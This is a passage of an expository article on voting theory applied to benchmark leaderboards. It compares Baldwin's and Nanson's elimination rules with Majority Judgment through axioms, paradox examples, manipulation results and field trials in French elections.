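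Another objection, from Electowiki, is that frequent near-ties for last place could lead to lawsuits and chaotic results. Foley also concedes that officials could elect the majority's choice more directly by looking for a Condorcet winner in the pairwise results and using total votes only if there isn't one. The economist Duncan Black proposed a system of this kind in 1958. In the eleven-question example, it would elect D, which has the highest Borda score, instead of F. Foley prefers the elimination count because it stays closest to the system Alaska already uses. An evaluator has no existing ballot system to preserve, so the case for using elimination on a benchmark must depend on the rankings it produces.

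## What the two elimination rules guarantee and where they fail

Both elimination rules always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and by Smith's 1973 theorem no way of awarding points by place other than the Borda count would give them that guarantee. For example, suppose there are three models, and first place earns 1 point, second s points and third none. Out of 21 questions, the models place in the order Y, X, Z on ten, Z, X, Y on another ten, and X, Y, Z on one. X beats each rival by 11 to 10. But X has only 1 + 20s points and its rivals have at least 10 each, so X comes last and is eliminated whenever s is below 0.45.

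If second place earns too much, X fails in a different way. Suppose ten questions rank the models in each of the orders X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; Y, Z, X; and Z, Y, X, and one more ranks them X, Y, Z. X beats each rival by 21 to 20 and has 21 points. Its rivals each have at least 10 + 20s, so X comes last whenever s is above 0.55. Larger sets of the same kind bring both limits arbitrarily close to one half, so only s = ½, which is Borda scoring with every score halved, avoids both failures.

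### Combining two sets of questions

If an evaluator splits a benchmark in two and the same model comes first on both parts, one would expect it to come first on the whole benchmark. Voting theorists call this property reinforcement. A single Borda count has it because the scores from the two parts add up, but repeated counting loses it. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule can satisfy reinforcement and also elect every Condorcet winner.

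A small example proves this. Two questions rank three models in the order Y, X, Z, two rank them X, Z, Y, and two rank them Z, Y, X. Y beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y, each by 4 to 2. Any rule has to put some model first, alone or in a tie. Suppose that model is X.

We now add three questions, two with the order X, Y, Z and one with Y, Z, X. X beats both rivals by 2 to 1 on these three, so a rule that elects Condorcet winners puts X first. Reinforcement requires X to come first on all nine questions. But on all nine, Y beats both X and Z by 5 to 4, so Y is the Condorcet winner. If the rule had put Y or Z first on the original six, the same argument would work with the names rotated.

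Young and Levenglick's proof used 13 voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, looked for the smallest possible number with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. They found that the conflict is unavoidable with eight voters, but that some Condorcet rules avoid it with seven or fewer.

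The nine questions also show how elimination in particular breaks reinforcement. Baldwin's rule and both versions of Nanson's rule tie all three models on the first six questions because their Borda scores are equal. Those six questions don't affect the first round, so Z is eliminated with or without them. Once Z is gone, the 4 to 2 majority for Y over X in those six questions reverses the order of the top two. Goto and Nakada use an example of this kind to prove that no elimination rule based on Borda scores can satisfy reinforcement for the whole ranking.

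### The axioms behind each rule

An axiom in voting theory is a condition that a rule should meet, and a characterisation is a proof that only one rule, or one family of rules, meets a given list of them. Young characterised the Borda count in 1974 with a list that included reinforcement for the whole ranking. Goto and Nakada keep reinforcement only for the first round of elimination. They start from five axioms:

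- Neutrality: renaming the models changes only the names in the result.
- Cancellation: if every pair of models splits the questions evenly, all the models tie.
- Weak Faithfulness: if there is only one question, its top model survives the first round.
- Bottom Consistency: if two sets of questions would each remove a model in the first round, the combined set removes it too. If they would remove exactly the same models, the combined set removes those and no others. A set on which all the models tie doesn't affect which models another set removes first.
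- Bottom Independence: the survivors finish in the order that the rule would give if the removed models had never taken part.

Although none of these five axioms involves Borda scores, Goto and Nakada prove that any rule meeting all of them removes the lowest Borda scorers in each round, up to some cutoff no higher than the average. The main step of the proof starts from three models in a perfectly balanced cycle, which differ only in name and so must tie. Adding such a cycle to other questions changes the pairwise counts but not any model's distance from the average Borda score, and by Bottom Consistency it can't change which models go out first. Two tables of pairwise margins that give the same distances differ only by cycles, so the first round can depend only on those distances. The guarantee for Condorcet winners then follows without being assumed as an axiom.

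That leaves the cutoff. Goto and Nakada fix it with further axioms, which are different for each rule.

| Rule | Further axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin | Strong Bottom Consistency | If two sets of questions have any first-round removals in common, the combined set removes exactly those |
| Strict Nanson | Survival Consistency | A model that survives the first round on both sets survives it on the combined set, unless everyone ties there |
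| Strict Nanson | Dummy Retention | A model that splits the questions evenly with every rival survives the first round, unless everyone ties |
| Nanson | Dummy Exclusion | A model that splits the questions evenly with every rival goes out in the first round |

A model that splits the questions evenly with every rival scores exactly the average. The two "dummy" axioms therefore distinguish Nanson's rule from the strict version. Dummy Retention seems more reasonable, since the alternative puts a model that loses to nobody in the same tier as one that loses to everybody.

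The strict version of Nanson's rule satisfies Survival Consistency, but Baldwin's rule does not. Suppose that on one set of questions X is 1 point below the average, Y is 2 below and Z is 3 above. On a second set, X is again 1 below, but Y is 3 above and Z is 2 below. Baldwin's rule removes Y first on the first set and Z first on the second, so X survives the first elimination both times. On the combined set, X is 2 below the average and Y and Z are each 1 above, so Baldwin's rule removes X first. Both versions of Nanson's rule avoid this reversal because they remove X on each set separately.

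Goto and Nakada regard Strong Bottom Consistency as more than a statement of reinforcement. If at least one model would be removed under both of two sets, the axiom keeps any model that would be removed under only one of them. It also prevents the bottom tier from growing when such sets are combined, so it partly determines how many models a round may remove, which they consider a separate question.

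*On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) gives an earlier characterisation of Baldwin's rule that uses the Condorcet condition. It considers rules that remove one candidate at a time and follow every possible way of breaking ties. It shows that any such rule satisfying versions of Strong Bottom Consistency and Bottom Independence, and a technical condition that lets a large enough group of voters outweigh a small one, must repeatedly remove the lowest scorer under some points system. By Smith's theorem, Baldwin's is the only one of these rules that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. Goto and Nakada need no Condorcet axiom, and their method also covers Nanson's rule.

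Brandt and colleagues characterise Nanson's rule for three candidates only, using monotonicity and invariance axioms. They also relate it to maximin, the rule that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Condorcet proposed maximin for three candidates. With three candidates, Nanson's winner is always one of maximin's winners, but Baldwin's need not be. In the eleven-question example with models D, E and F, maximin and Nanson's rule both elect D, whose only defeat is the narrowest of the three head-to-head defeats, while Baldwin's rule elects F.

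### Losing first place by improving

A rule is monotonic if a winner can't lose by moving up in some of the rankings while everything else stays the same. According to Freeman and colleagues, Smith also proved that a rule is never monotonic if it repeatedly removes the lowest scorer under a points system. Baldwin's rule works this way, so it isn't monotonic.

Suppose eleven questions rank three models, G, H and J. Two rank them G, H, J; two rank them H, J, G; five rank them J, G, H; and two rank them H, G, J. J then improves enough to overtake G on the last two questions, so those two also rank the models H, J, G.

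| | G | H | J | First out | Final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11 | 10 | 12 | H | J beats G, 7 to 4 |
| After | 9 | 10 | 14 | G | H beats J, 6 to 5 |

J lost first place because it improved. Its improvement moved G below H, even though H's position didn't change on any question. G was therefore eliminated first, which left J against H, the only model that beats it.

With three models, moving the winner up can't make it lose under Nanson's rule. The winner's score rises, neither rival's score rises, and the average stays the same, so every rival that was eliminated in the first round is eliminated again. Any surviving rival is one the winner already beat, and the winner now does at least as well against it. Here the average is 11, so Nanson's rule removes G and H together in both cases, and J wins.

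Under the strict version, a model that improves after a complete tie can fall in the ranking. Suppose five questions rank three models as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, Y > X > Z, and Z > X > Y twice. Every model scores 5, so all three tie for first place. If X overtakes Y on the third question, the scores become 6 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for Z. The strict version removes only Y, and Z then beats X by 3 to 2, so X falls to second. Nanson's own version removes both Y and Z and puts X first. This favours his original threshold, even though Dummy Retention is the more attractive axiom.

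With four models, both versions of Nanson's rule can violate monotonicity. *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules* (Felsenthal and Nurmi, 2018) proves that with more than three candidates, neither Nanson's rule nor Baldwin's is always safer than the other. One of its examples of Nanson's rule failing uses four candidates and 43 voters, but nine questions are enough to produce a failure.

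| Questions | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | U, R, S, T |
| 2 | T, R, S, U |
| 1 | T, R, U, S |
| 2 | S, T, R, U |
| 1 | S, R, T, U |

The scores are 16 for R, 14 each for S and T, and 10 for U. The average is 13.5, so only U is eliminated. Without U, the scores are 10 for R, 9 for S and 8 for T, and the average is 9. Nanson's rule removes S and T together, and R wins. The strict version removes only T, and R then beats S by 6 to 3.

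If R overtakes S on the last question, R's score rises to 17 and S's falls to 13, which is below the average, so S goes out in the first round with U. That leaves R and T, and T beats R by 5 to 4. R won before the change because S, which beats T, kept T's score down in the second round. This can't happen with only three models, since removing an additional rival leaves the winner as the only model remaining.

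Felsenthal and Nurmi point out that none of these failures can occur when there is a Condorcet winner. If the Condorcet winner moves up, it still beats everyone, so both rules still elect it. The failures can therefore occur only when there is a cycle or a tie, and in most of their examples the contest is very close.

How often Baldwin's rule violates monotonicity is known only for three candidates. *Borda elimination rule and monotonicity paradoxes in three-candidate elections* (Smaoui, Lepelley and Moyouwou, 2016) calculates how often a winner could lose by moving up in voters' rankings or a loser could win by moving down, assuming that every possible split of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Felsenthal and Nurmi give the result for very large electorates as 4.4%, compared with 5.7% for a plurality runoff and nearly 12% for removing the candidate with the most last places.

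Under the same assumption, 93.75% of elections have a Condorcet winner and are therefore safe. The vulnerable 4.4% all fall within the remaining 6.25%, so Baldwin's rule is vulnerable in about seven out of ten elections without a Condorcet winner. Felsenthal and Nurmi knew of no estimates for more than three candidates.

### Doing worse because a supporter voted

Participation is the corresponding property for voters who join an election. A rule satisfies it if no voter can get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Theorists call a violation the no-show paradox.

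Under Baldwin's rule, voters can make their favourite lose by voting. In Felsenthal and Nurmi's example, five voters rank three candidates X, Y, Z, four rank them Y, Z, X, and four rank them Z, X, Y. The candidates score 14, 13 and 12 respectively, so the rule eliminates Z, and X beats Y by 9 to 4. If two more voters submit the ranking X, Z, Y, their ballots lift Z above Y. The rule then eliminates Y instead, and Z beats X by 8 to 7.

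Nanson's rule avoids the paradox with three candidates, at least when there is a single winner both before and after the new voter joins. The new voter could be worse off only if their first choice stopped winning or their last choice started to win. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that neither can happen.

With four candidates, a single added voter can make their own first choice lose. In another of their examples, 18 voters give candidates a, b, c and d total scores of 28, 29, 34 and 17. The average is 27, so Nanson's rule removes d. It then removes a and b together, and c wins. Now add one voter who ranks the four c, b, d, a. That ballot leaves a at 28 but raises the average to 28.5, so the rule removes a and d together in the first round, and b then beats c by 10 to 9.

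Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that elects Condorcet winners suffers from the no-show paradox with four or more candidates. His proof used 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues report that later work reduced this to 12 and showed that 11 aren't enough. With three candidates, a Condorcet rule can avoid the paradox, as maximin does with a fixed tie-breaking order. Brandt and colleagues prove that if duplicating every ballot never changes a Condorcet rule's result, the rule can avoid the paradox only if its winners are always among maximin's. Baldwin's rule therefore suffers from the paradox even with three candidates.

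Electing Condorcet winners therefore leads to failures of participation and reinforcement, and changing the elimination threshold can't remove these failures altogether. Borda scoring satisfies both properties, but it doesn't always elect a model that beats every other. Majority Judgment doesn't always elect such a model either, and it has its own failures.

### Reversed rankings, clones and irrelevant alternatives

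Reversal symmetry requires that a candidate who is the only winner does not win when every voter's ranking is reversed. Narodytska and colleagues write that Nanson's rule satisfies it and Baldwin's doesn't. Nanson's own version satisfies it because a sole winner scores above the average in the first round, so on the reversed rankings it scores below the average and is eliminated immediately.

But the strict version, which Narodytska and colleagues use, can pick the same winner when every ranking is reversed. In the earlier five-question example, two questions rank the models X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. X scores exactly the average and wins under the strict version. When every ranking is reversed, X still scores the average, Y is eliminated, and X beats Z by 3 to 2 to win again. Baldwin's rule fails in the same way on the second G, H, J table, where H wins with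 both the original and the reversed rankings.

Neither elimination rule is independent of clones. Clones are candidates that sit next to each other in every ranking, as near-copies would. A rule is independent of clones if adding one never changes the result, except for which clone comes out ahead.

- In the first G, H, J table, Baldwin's rule puts J first. Add a near-copy of J that always sits beside it, with J ahead of the copy on six questions and behind it on five. G now has the lowest score and goes out first. The copy goes next, and H beats J by 6 to 5, so the copy has cost J the win.
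- In the five-question example, Nanson's rule puts Y first. Add a near-copy of X, with X ahead of it on three questions and behind it on two. The copy and Z fall below the average, and X beats Y by 3 to 2, so this time the copy has helped the original.

These failures also require a tie or a cycle, because a Condorcet winner still beats every other model after one of the others is cloned. Freeman and colleagues prove that, among the one-at-a-time elimination rules they study, only instant-runoff voting is independent of clones and respects unanimous rankings. Only Baldwin's rule always elects Condorcet winners, so none of these rules has all three properties.

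Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a much stronger requirement. Under it, the order of two models may depend only on how the questions rank those two. A rule that follows the majority when only two models are present can't meet this requirement when majority preferences form a cycle. In the first G, H, J table, both versions of Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule put J first, but H beats J when G is withdrawn.

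The elimination rules keep part of this property through Bottom Independence, which lets an evaluator delete the whole bottom tier of a leaderboard without changing the order of the models above it. Withdrawing a model from higher up can change the order of the rest. Baldwin's order in that table is J, G, H, and withdrawing G reverses J and H.

### Voting strategically

Some voters may rank the candidates insincerely to get a better result. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) summarises the classic theorems on this. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that always elects exactly one of three or more candidates is open to such manipulation, unless it makes one voter a dictator or can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Elimination can't prevent manipulation, but it might make manipulation rarer or harder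 to work out.

The main evidence on how often the two rules can be manipulated is a 2006 paper by Favardin and Lepelley. Goto and Nakada cite it as finding that, in three-candidate elections, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules are less open to manipulation than rules that add up points once. Narodytska and colleagues cite it only for Nanson's rule, which they describe as particularly resistant.

Narodytska and colleagues studied how hard it is for one voter who knows everyone else's ballot to make a particular candidate win. Under the ordinary Borda count, a fast algorithm can always find a ballot that works or show that none exists. Under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules the problem is NP-complete, as is the tie-breaking problem for Baldwin's rule. The voter has to consider how the ballot affects the whole sequence of eliminations, and ranking one rival lower may keep a more dangerous one in the race.

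When votes carry different weights and a group works together, Baldwin's rule is hard to manipulate in this sense with three candidates, but Nanson's rule becomes hard only with four. With three candidates under Nanson's rule, the group needs to try only two ballots, which both put its favourite first and differ in the order of the other two. If the favourite doesn't win when the whole group casts either of these ballots, no other combination of votes from the group will make it win.

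NP-completeness describes the worst case as the number of candidates grows, so it doesn't show that a typical election is hard to manipulate. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, and a lone voter with a computer can test them all. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out shortcuts that usually succeed.

Narodytska and colleagues tested several shortcuts on 3,000 elections with five candidates and five sincere voters, excluding those the chosen candidate had already won. With random ballots, a method that tries to keep the rivals' average scores level found the smallest successful group of manipulators 99.8% of the time under Borda, 75.8% under Baldwin's rule and 78.0% under Nanson's. Elimination made the best attack harder to find, but this simple method still usually found it.

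A shortcut can also succeed without finding the smallest group of manipulators, because all the shortcuts eventually elect the chosen candidate if enough manipulators join. The simplest shortcut ranks the chosen candidate first and the others in reverse order of their current scores. In random elections with 128 candidates and 128 sincere voters, it needed about 12 extra ballots on average under either rule. It needed more than 80 when the sincere voters' rankings were more alike. In these tests, agreement among the sincere voters protected the result far more than the difficulty of the calculation did.

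## Majority Judgment: ranking by the median grade

Majority Judgment ranks each model by its median grade. It uses no rounds or head-to-head comparisons, so the A, B, C example needs only one line per model.

| Model | Grades from lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 8 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

C comes first, B second and A third, the reverse of the accuracy order. C wins because it scored 6 on four of the seven questions. C's three 1s and A's three 9s don't affect their medians because they all lie away from the middle.

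Balinski and Laraki proposed the rule in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), for elections and for juries that judge wines, skaters or pianists. Their 2011 book, *Majority Judgment*, sets out the full theory. They took the central idea from Francis Galton, who wrote to *Nature* in 1907 about juries that must agree on a sum of money. Galton recommended the middle estimate, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

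The same reasoning explains the rule's name. C's grade was at least 6 on four of the seven questions and at most 6 on all seven, so a final grade of 5 would be too low for a majority of the questions, and a 7 would be too high for all of them.

When the number of grades is even, Majority Judgment uses the lower median. *Judge: Don't Vote!* (Balinski and Laraki, 2014) gives the example of one skater with marks of 10.9 and 9.8 and another with 10.5 and 10.2. The lower median ranks the second skater first because 10.2 is higher than 9.8, and that skater's judges also agree more closely. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among rules that pick a middle grade, only the lower median always favours the closer agreement in such cases. The upper median always favours the wider disagreement, so the choice depends on whether one thinks agreement should be rewarded.

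### The majority value

With so few possible grades, models will often share a median. The full tie-break removes one median grade from each tied model, recomputes the medians, and repeats until the medians differ. Three new models, S, T and U, all have a median of 5 over seven questions.

| Model | Grades | Total | Grades in order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 36 | 5, 5, 6, 2, 8, 1, 9 |
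| T | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 36 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 7, 3, 7 |
| U | 1, 2, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 37 | 5, 5, 7, 2, 8, 1, 9 |

To compare S with T, we first remove a 5 from each. Each then has six grades, with a lower median of 5. We remove another 5 from each, which leaves S with 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and T with 3, 4, 5, 7, 7. S now ranks ahead because its median is 6 and T's is 5. The accuracy order would tie them, with 36 correct trials each.

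Balinski and Laraki call the sequence in the last column the majority value. To rank two models, we compare their grades at the first entry where their sequences differ, and the model with the higher grade ranks first. Each pair of these three models first differs at the third entry, which gives the order U, S, T.

The sequence starts at the middle of the sorted grades and works outwards. With an odd number of grades, the middle one comes first, then the next below, the next above, and so on. With an even number, the lower middle grade comes first, then the upper middle grade, then the next below, the next above, and so on. Every grade appears in the sequence, so two models can tie only if they have the same grades, though perhaps on different questions.

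A jury at Université Paris-Dauphine needed this tie-break in 2015, when six judges graded six students applying for doctoral fellowships. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) reports that one student received one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Another received two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. Both had a median of Very Good. After two removals, the first student's median was still Very Good but the second's had dropped to Good, so the first ranked higher. Three judges had graded the second student higher, two had graded the first higher, and one had graded them equally.

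### The majority gauge

The short tie-break uses only two numbers for each model, the share p of its grades above its median and the share q below it. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) mark the median with a plus if p > q and a minus if p ≤ q. Models with the same median then rank as follows.

- A plus ranks above a minus.
- Between two pluses, the larger p ranks higher.
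- Between two minuses, the smaller q ranks higher.

S has three grades above 5 and two below, so its gauge is 5+. T has two above and two below, so its gauge is 5−. S ranks ahead of T, as it did under the majority value.

S and U show where the two tie-breaks differ. The gauge depends only on how many grades lie on each side of the median, not on how far away they are, so it ties S and U, which each have three grades above 5 and two below. Stripping medians puts U ahead because the first grade it reaches above the median is a 7 for U and a 6 for S.

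Whenever the gauge separates two models, it agrees with the majority value. Stripping works outwards from the middle, so the first grade it reaches that differs from the median is on the side with more grades. If the two sides have the same number of grades, it reaches the lower grade first, so p = q must count as a minus.

In their 2017 paper, Balinski and Laraki describe the gauge slightly differently. They find the largest of the two models' four p and q values. If it is a p, that model is ahead, and if it is a q, that model is behind. This gives the same result as the 2011 version unless two of the shares are equal. Suppose T meets a model V with grades 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6. T's p and q are both 2/7, the largest share, so the 2017 version gives no answer. Under the 2011 version both models have a minus and V has the smaller q, so V is ahead, and stripping medians gives the same result.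 The 2017 version assumes a large electorate, in which exact ties between shares are very rare. Such ties are not so rare on a benchmark with a few dozen questions, and a computer can find the majority value as easily as the gauge.

Scorio, a Python library with functions for ranking models from repeated trials, uses the majority value. Its documentation describes the tie-break as "majority-gauge style", but the code removes one lower median at a time from each model. The code would therefore rank U above S, and anyone who reimplemented the function from the documentation could get a different leaderboard.

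The 2009 vote for the Louis Lyons Award for journalism shows how much the tie-break can matter. Nineteen fellows of Harvard's Nieman Foundation used Majority Judgment to choose the winner. They graded five nominees on seven levels, which the 2014 article codes from 0 to 6. One nominee won easily with a median of 6, and two others tied with a median of 5.

| Nominee | Grades above 5 | Grades of 5 | Grades below 5 | Total |
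|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | 2 | 11 | 6 | 77 |
| Third place | 6 | 5 | 8 | 78 |

Both nominees have a minus, so the one with fewer grades below the median ranks higher. The nominee in third place has the higher total, and six fellows graded that nominee above the other, while four did the reverse. Ranking by average or by head-to-head vote would have reversed their order.

### Why grades instead of rankings

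Balinski and Laraki begin their case for majority judgment by comparing rankings with grades. A ranking shows that a voter placed a candidate second, but not whether the voter thought that candidate excellent or merely the least bad of the rest. Juries usually give grades instead, on a scale whose meaning the judges share, which Balinski and Laraki call a common language.

They assume only that everyone understands the order of the grades. A step from Good to Very Good needn't be worth the same as a step from Very Good to Excellent. If the steps have no fixed size, adding grades up makes little sense, because the result depends on which numbers we choose to stand for them. S and T, for example, have the same total, but S leads by 236 to 198 if we square every grade, and T leads by 15.7 to 15.2 if we take square roots. S stays ahead under the majority value in both cases, because neither change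 affects the order of the grades. This argument is weaker for a benchmark, where a grade of 6 is a count of six correct trials and an evaluator can add the counts without inventing a scale.

Another reason is that the order of two candidates depends only on their own grades. Figure skating's governing body used to rank skaters by a method that lacked this property. It turned judges' marks into rankings, counted head-to-head wins and broke ties by Borda score. Balinski and Laraki took the marks that nine judges gave the six leading men in the short program of the 2001 Four Continents Championships, and worked out the standings for a different order of skating.

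- With only Honda, Weiss and Tamura on the ice so far, the order was Weiss, Honda, Tamura.
- After Savoie skated, Weiss and Honda were tied.
- After Li and Eldredge skated, Honda was ahead and Weiss was tied with Tamura.

The order of the first three changed twice, although none of them skated again. Under Majority Judgment, it would have stayed Honda, Weiss, Tamura. The elimination rules have the same weakness as the skating rule. In the earlier example with G, H and J, withdrawing G reversed the order of J and H.

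In an election, this independence holds only if voters keep their grades when a candidate withdraws, and voters who grade candidates relative to each other might change them. On a benchmark, it holds automatically because a model's number of correct trials doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

### What independence costs, and Arrow's theorem

Balinski and Laraki prove that this kind of independence limits the information a method can use. If a method treats voters alike, treats candidates alike, never produces a cycle and ranks two candidates without regard to the others, it can use only each candidate's collection of grades and must ignore who gave which grade.

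To see why, suppose X and Y get the same grade from every voter except two. Voter 1 gives X an 8 and Y a 3, and voter 2 gives X a 3 and Y an 8. Exchanging these two voters' grades can't change the result, because the method treats voters alike. But the exchange produces the same table as swapping the names X and Y, which should reverse the result, so X and Y must tie. Any rearrangement of a candidate's grades is a series of such swaps, so candidates with the same collection of grades always tie.

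Majority Judgment and the accuracy order both ignore which question gave which grade, but pairwise comparison depends on it. Suppose we swap A's 9s on Q1 to Q3 in the A, B, C table with its 3s on Q5 to Q7. A's total and median stay the same, so the accuracy order is still A, B, C and Majority Judgment still gives C, B, A. But A now beats B by 5 to 2, B still beats C by 4 to 3, and C beats A by 4 to 3. This is a cycle, so B is no longer a Condorcet winner. An evaluator who cares how two models compare on the same question loses that information with Majority Judgment.

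Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can follow unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter complete control, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority Judgment meets the corresponding conditions for grades. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because grades carry information that rankings leave out.

Grading escapes Arrow's theorem only if the grades mean the same thing to every voter. If each voter had a private scale that we could stretch or squeeze without changing the meaning of the grades, only the order of that voter's grades would carry information, and Arrow's theorem would apply again. Balinski and Laraki prove a version of this for grading methods and conclude that people can't reach a consistent collective decision without a common language.

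If C's grade on Q1 in the running example is lowered from 6 to 2, Q1 still ranks the models A, B, C, so no pairwise count changes and Nanson's and Baldwin's rules give the same order as before. But C's median also falls from 6 to 2, which moves C from first place to last under majority judgment. That result would be an error if a 2 on Q1 meant the same as a 6 on the other questions, so whether trial counts on easy and hard questions share a scale is a serious question for a benchmark.

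For elections, the evidence that voters share a scale is indirect, and Balinski and Laraki concede that no experiment can test it directly. They note that voters in different trials used each grade at similar rates, and that party supporters gave their own party's candidates higher grades than general electorates gave to a full field. Both findings fit a shared scale, but they could also occur if individual voters understood the grades differently and the differences averaged out.

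### What an exaggerating voter can gain

A median also limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose seven voters give a candidate the grades of S, and the voter who gave an 8 wants the final grade to be higher. Changing the 8 to a 10 raises the mean from 5.14 to 5.43 but leaves the median at 5. By changing their grades, voters above the median can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and voters below can only raise it or leave it unchanged. A voter whose grade equals the median may be able to move it either way but already has the result they want.

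Balinski and Laraki's strategy theorem concerns methods that turn one candidate's grades into a final grade, treat all voters alike, return the shared grade when all voters agree, and never lower the result when voters raise their grades. Such a method is strategy-proof in grading if voters who gave a grade above the final one can't raise it and voters who gave a grade below it can't lower it. The only methods with this property are those that sort the grades and always take the one in a fixed position, such as the highest, the third highest or the middle one.

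Honest grading is then the best strategy whatever the other voters do, assuming that voters want each candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think the candidate deserves. This assumption is reasonable for a conscientious wine judge, but not for someone who cares only about who wins.

Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading method can remove every incentive to exaggerate for voters who care about the order. The fixed-position methods offer a weaker protection. Suppose candidate Y finishes above X, but a voter graded X above Y and wants to lower Y and raise X. The voter can lower Y's median only if they graded Y at or above it. Their grade for X is higher still, and X's median is no higher than Y's, so their grade for X is already above X's median and increasing it has no effect. The same argument works in the other direction. The voter can therefore lower Y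 or raise X, but never both, while under an average a voter can usually do both.

Majority Judgment uses the median to limit manipulation in the worst case. With the median, only about half of the voters could be useful to someone bribing them to move a candidate's final grade in one direction. If the final grade were instead the average, highest or lowest grade, there are cases in which every voter could be useful.

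This protection covers the median and the gauge but not the full majority value. U has the same grades as S, except with a 7 in place of one 6. A voter who had already graded the candidate above the median could make that change and break a tie in the candidate's favor that the gauge would have left unbroken.

If the average had decided the 2001 skating result, each of the nine judges could have obtained exactly their preferred order by changing only their own marks. Under Majority Judgment, only one judge could have done so. Two could have gained nothing, four could have swapped two adjacent skaters, and the other two could have lifted a favourite from sixth place, one to fourth and one to third. These figures assume that each judge knew everyone else's marks. Benchmark questions have no favourites, so the median's main benefit for a leaderboard is that a few extreme grades can't move it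 very far.

### Trials with wine judges and voters

Organisers of a wine competition near Bordeaux, Les Citadelles du Vin, tested the rule in June 2006. The competition had 1,247 wines and 60 judges, who worked in juries of up to five and graded wines from Mediocre to Excellent. A preliminary evaluation found that the median grade distinguished the wines correctly, but it recommended a longer scale because 97% of the grades fell on only three of the five levels.

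The first large test with voters took place in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, on 22 April 2007, during the first round of the French presidential election. In three of the town's twelve precincts, people who had voted officially could then grade all twelve candidates, from Excellent to To Reject, on a second ballot. A blank counted as To Reject. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially, 1,752 (74%) took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid.

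| Candidate | Official vote in the three precincts | Grades above median | Median | Grades below median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 25.5% | 44.3% | Good+ | 30.6% |
| Royal | 29.9% | 39.4% | Good− | 41.5% |
| Sarkozy | 29.0% | 38.9% | Good− | 46.9% |
| Le Pen | 5.9% | 25.7% | To Reject | none |

François Bayrou, a centrist who came third in the official count, won under Majority Judgment. Jean-Marie Le Pen fell from fourth place to last because 74% of the ballots rejected him. The grades imply that Bayrou would have beaten every other candidate head to head, so Nanson's and Baldwin's rules would have chosen him too.

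The rules disagreed in one of the three precincts. Royal and Bayrou both had Good+ there, and Royal ranked first because 42.4% of her grades were above Good, compared with 40.8% of his. She also had more grades below Good, 40.1% to his 31.4%, but the gauge uses only the share above the median grade when both candidates have a plus. On the same ballots, Bayrou beat her head to head by 53.5% to 46.5%.

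Voters seem to have found the ballot manageable, and most completed it in about a minute. Only 52% gave anyone an Excellent, and a third gave their highest grade to more than one candidate, which they couldn't have done in a strict ranking. The grades predicted that Royal would get 52.3% against Sarkozy in these precincts, and she got 51.3% in the second round two weeks later. But the precincts weren't representative of France, and the experimental ballots didn't count towards the result. Balinski and Laraki note that participants had no reason to grade strategically, so we can't tell from the trial how voters would behave if the rule decided an election.

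Students from the École Polytechnique ran two more trials during the Socialist Party's presidential primary on 9 October 2011. In Alfortville, 284 people, 61% of those who voted officially, used both Majority Judgment and approval voting, in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. François Hollande won under both. When asked which system let them express their opinions better, 63% chose Majority Judgment and 31% chose approval voting.

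In Fresnes, 457 people, 77% of the official voters, both graded and ranked the six candidates. Hollande won under Majority Judgment with a median grade of Excellent, ahead of Martine Aubry with Very Good. On the rankings, Aubry beat Hollande by 50.2% to 49.8% and also had the higher Borda score. The full-grade difference between their medians makes Hollande's lead look larger than it was, because just over half of voters (50.3%) graded him Excellent or better and just under half (48.5%) graded Aubry that high.

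The 2014 article uses the primary ballots to simulate strategic voting. In each of 10,000 random samples, 30% of the voters who prefer the runner-up give the runner-up the best possible grade or place and the winner the worst. The table shows how often this changed the winner.

| Method | Alfortville, 101 ballots | Alfortville, 151 ballots | Fresnes, 101 ballots | Fresnes, 151 ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
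| Majority Judgment | 0% | 0% | 10.7% | 44.1% |
| One vote each, most votes wins | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 50.1% |
| Approval voting | 33.2% | 75.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Borda count | not tested | not tested | 99.9% | 100% |

Majority Judgment did much better than the Borda count and slightly better than ordinary voting, but it was far from immune in Fresnes, where the race was close. Balinski and Laraki attribute the zeros in Alfortville partly to Hollande's comfortable lead there. The simulations don't include Nanson's or Baldwin's rule, so we can't tell from the Borda figures how those two would compare.

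A national poll of 993 people in April 2012, just before the next presidential election, shows how much a close result can depend on the sample. Balinski and Laraki selected 737 ballots whose first choices matched the official first-round vote. Among these, Hollande came first with Good+ and Bayrou second with Good−. Among all 993 ballots, Bayrou was ahead of Hollande. In both sets of ballots, Bayrou did much better than in the official vote, where he finished fifth with 9%.

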